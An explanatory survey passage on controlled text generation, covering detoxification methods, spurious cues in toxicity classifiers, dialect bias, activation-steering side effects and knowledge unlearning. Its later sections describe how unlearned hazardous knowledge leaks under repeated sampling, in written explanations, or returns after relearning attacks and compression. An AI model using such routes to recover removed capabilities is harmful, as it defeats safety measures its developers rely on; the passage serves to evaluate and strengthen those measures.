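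The DExperts paper contains an early example. CTRL, which takes a control code, had learned about tone from Amazon product reviews. Liu and colleagues put its code for reviews in front of each prompt, with a rating of 5.0 to get positive text or 1.0 to get negative text. The prompts came from ordinary web pages, and GPT-2 Large continued them positively about as often as negatively.

| Method | Positive text when positive text was wanted | Positive text when negative text was wanted | Difference (points) | Perplexity of the positive text |
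|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 61.81% | 37.63% | 24 | 43.79 |
| DAPT on web text | 77.24% | 33.28% | 44 | 30.52 |
| Film-review expert alone | 79.83% | 24.32% | 56 | 64.32 |
| DExperts | 94.46% | 3.77% | 91 | 45.83 |

CTRL is a separate model and may favour one tone regardless of the setting, so the difference between the two settings is the fairest measure of control. By that measure, its star ratings had little effect. Its training text paired star ratings with product reviews, so the model had probably learned what five stars mean for a review but not for a sentence about politics.

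The film-review experts reached the wanted tone more often but tended to steer every text towards films. In DExperts, the expert and anti-expert share this bias, so it largely cancels out. DAPT, which was trained on web pages like those the prompts came from, produced the most fluent text of the four.

Control does sometimes carry over. Quark reduced toxicity on story prompts as well as on the web prompts it had trained on.

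### How a classifier learns the wrong cue

Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, explain why a classifier that works in one setting can fail in another. They consider the simplest use of a classifier, which is to let the model write several texts and keep one that the classifier calls harmless. The probability of meeting a certain text with a certain label is

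P(text, label) = P(text) · P(label | text).

The first factor changes with every prompt, but the second should be the same everywhere, since whether a text is an insult doesn't depend on the website it appears on. A classifier can only estimate the second factor from its training texts, and it may learn a cue that predicts the label only in those texts.

Their example is grammar. Suppose that 80% of toxic posts on some forum contain a grammatical error, compared with 20% of harmless posts, and that the two kinds are equally common. A classifier that labels posts toxic only when they contain errors would be right 80% of the time. But a language model rarely makes grammatical errors, so the same classifier would label nearly all of the model's text harmless, including insults. If the pattern were reversed, with errors in 80% of the harmless texts and 20% of the toxic ones, the classifier would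 be right only 20% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues built the reversed case by having GPT-3 insert grammatical mistakes into the toxic comments of a training set and the harmless comments of a test set. They also flipped a quarter of the true labels, which made grammar a more reliable guide than meaning. An ordinary classifier was right on 6% of the test comments, compared with 50% for random guessing.

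Their remedy groups the training comments by the strength of the cue and penalises a classifier whose loss varies between groups. Suppose that one classifier has losses of 0.1 and 0.7 on two groups and another has 0.45 on both. The first has a lower average, 0.40, but a variance of 0.09. If the penalty is the variance itself, their totals are 0.49 and 0.45, so training favours the second. Grouping the comments by their number of grammatical errors raised accuracy from 6% to 16% at the strongest penalty. The classifier was still much less accurate than a coin toss, even though the researchers knew the cue and had grouped the comments by it.

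In practice nobody knows the cue. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest a way to find groups without naming it:

1. Corrupt each comment so that its meaning disappears and only possible cues remain, for example by scrambling the words or keeping only details such as who posted it.
2. Train a classifier on what is left.
3. Put comments with similar predictions in the same group.

They tested this on text that GPT-3 wrote from two kinds of prompts: web prompts from the shared toxicity test, and a template that asked for an offensive statement by a member of a given profession. An ordinary classifier trained on news-site comments scored an F1 of 0.54 on the web prompts and 0.16 on the template prompts. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, and its maximum is 1.

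No version of the remedy helped significantly when the researchers chose its settings using the training comments. When they used samples of the new text instead, the best version reduced the loss on the template prompts from 1.02 to 0.69, but its F1 score rose only from 0.14 to 0.18, well within the variation between runs. The classifier had become less confident in its mistakes but hardly better at finding toxic text.

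The Perspective API, the standard grader, agreed poorly with human labels on the same prompts, scoring 0.36 on the web prompts and 0.15 on the template prompts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zheng and colleagues tested only filtering, but Quark's reward and the classifiers in FUDGE and LTLA could learn false cues in the same way.

### Dialects and minority groups

A toxicity classifier can mistake African-American English or the name of a minority group for a sign of abuse. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) explain in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that annotators who don't know the dialect often misjudge it as toxic, and that many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of those groups appear more often in toxic text.

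"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" tests GPT-2 Medium detoxified with DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and a filter that kept the least toxic of ten samples. It compares dialects using non-toxic tweets in African-American English and versions with the same meaning in White-Aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

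Stronger steering widened the gap in perplexity between African-American English and White-Aligned English. Untreated GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English. At the strongest GeDi setting the researchers plotted, it was almost 400 times as high. That figure probably exaggerates the harm, since perplexity can rise enormously when a method makes a few words nearly impossible. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was close to infinite.

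Human ratings are easier to interpret. Xu and colleagues gave each method the first halves of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in White-Aligned English, then asked people to compare its continuations with those of untreated GPT-2. The methods reduced toxicity, but their text was worse after the African-American English prompts, especially at staying on topic. Raters preferred GeDi's text to GPT-2's for staying on topic only half as often after these prompts as after the White-Aligned ones.

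Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* when they removed toxic documents before training. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models at DeepMind on web text filtered with the Perspective API. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. They then measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity.

Without filtering, the loss was almost the same on sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). Filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. It also raised the loss more on text about minority ethnic groups than on text about European Americans. The loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. So filtering can create a bias that the model didn't have before.

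The effect on toxicity itself was more even than the automatic scores suggested. Welbl and colleagues used tweets in the two dialects as prompts:

| Model | Toxicity probability, African-American prompts | Toxicity probability, White-Aligned prompts | Human toxicity score, African-American prompts | Human toxicity score, White-Aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
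| Strictest filter | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The API rated the continuations of African-American prompts as more toxic before and after filtering. The human raters found no clear difference, though with 100 samples in each group they could have missed a small one.

After strong detoxification, most of the texts that the API still rated above 0.75 were false alarms. Of the texts from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering these scores further would mostly teach the model to avoid the word.

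Welbl and colleagues also show that a small rise in loss does not rule out a large bias. Suppose that a filter keeps every possible text with a probability of at least ε. The probability of a text of n tokens can then fall to no less than ε times its old value, so the loss per token rises by at most

−(1/n) · log ε.

If a filter discarded 99% of the texts about women and each text was 100 tokens long, the loss would rise by at most 0.046. Readers would notice that texts about women were missing long before the change was apparent in the loss.

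Both studies examined small English models from before chat training became common. Neither tested DExperts or Quark, which can inherit the same biases.

### Other languages and the side effects of steering

Newer research on steering covers more methods and more kinds of damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerScope, a test suite released in October that covers prompting, fine-tuning and *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal vectors while it writes. The simplest version of activation steering, DiffMean, averages those vectors separately over texts with and without a concept, then adds the difference to the model's vectors. SteerScope does not include methods that add helper models' logits, such as DExperts.

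The researchers trained each method on English examples and then tested it on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how clearly it expressed the wanted concept, its relevance to the prompt and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which gives the lowest score extra weight. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 1.0.

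The table gives results for Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, relative to the same model without steering.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Gain in concept, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Share of overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning a small adapter | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
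| Fine-tuning the whole model | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 68% |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |
| FLAS, a trained steering network | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 43% |

For most methods the concept carried over well to the other languages, but relevance fell further there for 11 of 13 methods, and fluency for 9. A developer who checked only whether the steering still worked in Korean would miss this drop in quality. The shares in the last column may be slightly too low, because the researchers chose each method's strength on the same English prompts they used for comparison. The experiment tested adding a concept, so its results may not apply to removing toxicity.

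Side effects are a problem in English too. Yang and colleagues averaged 11 measures of damage, including losses in fluency, general knowledge and mathematics and changes in social bias and refusals. The damage generally grew with the strength of the steering. On Gemma models with two and nine billion parameters, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt also did more damage on average. This result depends partly on weighting all 11 measures equally, and individual methods beat the prompt on particular abilities. When a prompt is too weak, activation steering can still be useful because its strength is easy to raise.

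### From a general tone to a particular word

A model that follows a general instruction may still fail at a precise one. Xu, Xu and colleagues tested this in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (March 2026) with SteerEval, a benchmark that sets targets for language features, sentiment and personality, each at three levels of detail. For language features, the model might have to be more redundant at the first level, rephrase each point immediately at the second, and include the characters "(i.e.," at the third. A third-level target for sentiment is the word "hooray".

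The benchmark compares prompting with three kinds of activation steering. DiffMean and PCA calculate a direction from the model's internal vectors, while RePS learns one from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives results for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Each figure is the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency scores on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged over the three subjects.

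| Method | General aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Written prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| PCA | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

DiffMean did as well as the prompt on general aims but was useless for exact wording. The averages in the paper's text are slightly lower for activation steering but show the same steep drop. Two other models, from the Qwen and Llama families, also did much worse with activation steering at the finest level. Stronger steering often failed to produce the required words and made the answers worse.

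Prompting has an advantage at this level because the prompt can name the word. A steering direction that makes text more enthusiastic favours hundreds of cheerful words, including "hooray". This suggests that such a direction would also be a clumsy way to remove a verbal tic, although SteerEval only tested whether models could add words. Methods that change logits can target a single token directly.

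### Familiar demands in new combinations

A developer may want text that is both cheerful and inquisitive but have no examples of that combination. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Seen to Unseen*, tested whether models could combine attributes they had learned in other pairings. The conversations in their data had labels for emotion, such as happiness or surprise, and for what the speaker was doing, such as asking a question. The models trained on 18 combinations and then had to generate text for six new ones.

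A model trained with CTRL-style control codes expressed the right emotion in 71.27% of its replies for combinations seen in training and 67.34% for new ones. It produced the right kind of utterance in 43.15% and 33.50% of replies, respectively. FUDGE and PPLM, which steer during generation, had mixed results on the new combinations. FUDGE raised emotion accuracy from the unsteered model's 50.36% to 60.10%, but slightly lowered accuracy for the kind of utterance, from 27.82% to 27.21%.

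Zeng and colleagues' own method, DCG, passes the words for both attributes through one shared layer, which turns them into vectors placed before the conversation. It also trains the model to find the right reply more likely under the right combination than under wrong ones. If c is the right combination, the added loss is

−log( P(reply | c) / ( P(reply | c) + Σ P(reply | c′) ) ),

where the sum runs over wrong combinations c′. Suppose that the reply has a probability of 0.02 under the right labels and 0.02 under one wrong set. The loss is then 0.69. If the probability under the wrong labels falls to 0.005, the loss falls to 0.22.

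DCG lost only 0.41 points on emotion and 0.11 on the kind of utterance when the combinations were new. This suggests that the larger drop with control codes did not happen simply because the new combinations were harder. However, DCG's accuracy had less room to fall, because it got the kind of utterance right about 39% of the time on familiar combinations, four points less often than the model with control codes.

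Joining two separately trained controls worked less well. When Zeng and colleagues concatenated a learned prompt for emotion with one for the kind of utterance, the vectors for all 24 combinations formed only about four clusters, one for each kind of utterance, so the combined prompt barely distinguished the emotions.

### A classifier can approve a setting that produces gibberish

In the tests so far, a reader of the output could see that control had weakened, but a developer who trusts the internal measurements may see nothing wrong. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, August 2026) describes such a failure in *concept-bottleneck* models, which pass the wanted attributes through a short list of numbers, called a code, that controls the text generator.

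During training, an encoder turns a restaurant review into a code, and the generator learns to reproduce the review from it. Small classifiers learn to predict the review's sentiment, cuisine and tense, and the writer's gender, from the code. After training, a request for a new review comes with no text to encode, so an obvious way to get a code is to search for one that the classifiers label with the wanted attributes.

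The search succeeds and the text fails. Bing and Shao compared it with a small network that learns the average code for each set of labels:

| Base model | Attributes right, code from the search | Attributes right, average code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 42.99% | 55.18% |
| GPT-2 Medium, 355 million | 46.88% | 61.50% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 41.47% | 76.10% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45.34% | 64.18% |

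Guessing would average 42.5% across the four attributes, because three have two options each and cuisine has five. A language model judge found no fluent review among 20 texts from the search, even though the training measurements looked good and the classifiers gave the codes high scores.

The two columns come from different tests. The search had to produce combinations from the training data, while the average code had to produce one that was missing from it, which should favour the search, if anything. The average code also did better when half of all combinations were missing from training.

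The classifiers were trained on codes of real reviews, but the search did nothing to keep the new code similar to those. With each number scaled by its normal spread, the new code was more than three times as far from the training codes as a real review's code was. In Llama, codes found this way disturbed the generator's internal state about 40 times as much as normal codes did. Contrastive decoding had a similar problem with the absurd token "NetMessage".

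Penalising codes that were far from the training codes raised accuracy to 57.4% on GPT-2 and 52.8% on Llama, but the average code still did better in matched tests. Many other methods that steer with classifiers include such a restraint, such as PPLM, which penalises large departures from the original model's predictions. Bing and Shao show what can happen without one, and their remedy applies only to models with this kind of code.

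### Asking again until the answer leaks

Most tests of knowledge unlearning have the model answer each question once, always choosing the most probable token. People who use a chatbot get randomly sampled answers and can ask again. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what that changes. If s₁ to s_k are scores for how much each of k answers reveals, then

leak@k = the expected value of max(s₁, …, s_k).

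Toxicity probability in the shared toxicity test is already a measure of this kind. It is leak@25 if a toxic continuation scores 1 and any other scores 0.

To estimate the measure, the researchers sample 200 answers per question and calculate how likely a random selection of k answers is to include a leak. If c of n answers leak, that probability is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With two leaks in 200 answers, a single answer has a 1% chance of leaking, and a set of 128 has an 87% chance of including a leak.

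The main experiment used TOFU's invented authors and a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters. An answer counted as a leak if another model judged that it implied the correct answer.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
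| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues go too far in concluding that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. The retrained model never saw the facts, yet it reached 0.622, so much of the rise must come from lucky guesses or a lenient judge. In a related test on news articles, a model that had never seen the article was asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. It gave the right answer, 669, in at least one of its 64 samples. NPO still leaks more than the retrained model, by about 0.12 at 128 answers, but BLUR-NPO leaks less.

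Leakage depends heavily on how the program samples. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.2, leakage hardly rose as the program drew more answers, because it usually had only the most probable token to choose from. At p = 1 it could draw any token. Once it drew the first token of a forgotten fact, the model often continued with the rest with high probability, because unlearning had made the beginning of the fact unlikely but left much of the remainder in place.

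RULE targets leaks that appear under repeated sampling. After ordinary unlearning, it samples several answers to each question, adds those that leak to the set of texts to be forgotten, and trains again. Like Quark, it uses the model's own mistakes as training data. Its result on TOFU is impressive but overstates how well the method works, since RULE trained on the test questions and could use the same kind of judge to find leaks. On news articles, its score at 16 answers was 0.50, compared with 0.54 for BLUR-NPO and 0.77 for NPO. Distilled Divergence Decoding withstood repeated sampling about as well as retraining did.

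The chance of at least one toxic text also grows with the number of texts a model generates. For Quark, this probability is 0.035 over 25 continuations. Over 128, which is still far fewer than a popular service generates, it would be about 0.17 if every prompt carried the same risk, and somewhat lower otherwise.

### Explanations and later training

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that an unlearned model may choose the wrong letter on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and then give the correct information while explaining its choice. Scoring only the letter would count this as successful forgetting, so they also had a language model grade free-form answers, including any reasoning in them.

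Checking a model's written reasoning for leaks can make control look more effective than it is. A model unlearned with NPO scored zero for leaks in its free-form answers because it wrote gibberish. In the multiple-choice version, it chose "Sorry, I don't know the answer" more than 90% of the time when that option was available. Developers testing whether control extends to written reasoning also need to check that the reasoning is still coherent.

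Even a model that passes such tests may fail them after further training. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, trained unlearned models on most of the forgotten questions and tested them on the rest, which had little in common with the training questions. On questions about cyberattacks, unlearning had lowered one model's accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, and the further training raised it to 54.6%. The model had evidently kept knowledge that the training questions did not supply. Earlier studies they cite found that even fine-tuning on an unrelated task can undo unlearning.

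Xiao and colleagues trace this to the way a model's internal vectors vary. A few main directions account for most of the variation, and unlearning mostly changes the model along them. Further training quickly reverses those changes. Aiming the unlearning at the many minor directions worked better, and combining this with another technique limited the recovery to 31.6% in their best result on the same questions.

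Compression can also undo unlearning. It saves memory by storing each weight less precisely, so if unlearning has moved a weight only from 0.412 to 0.409, rounding to two decimal places turns both values into 0.41.
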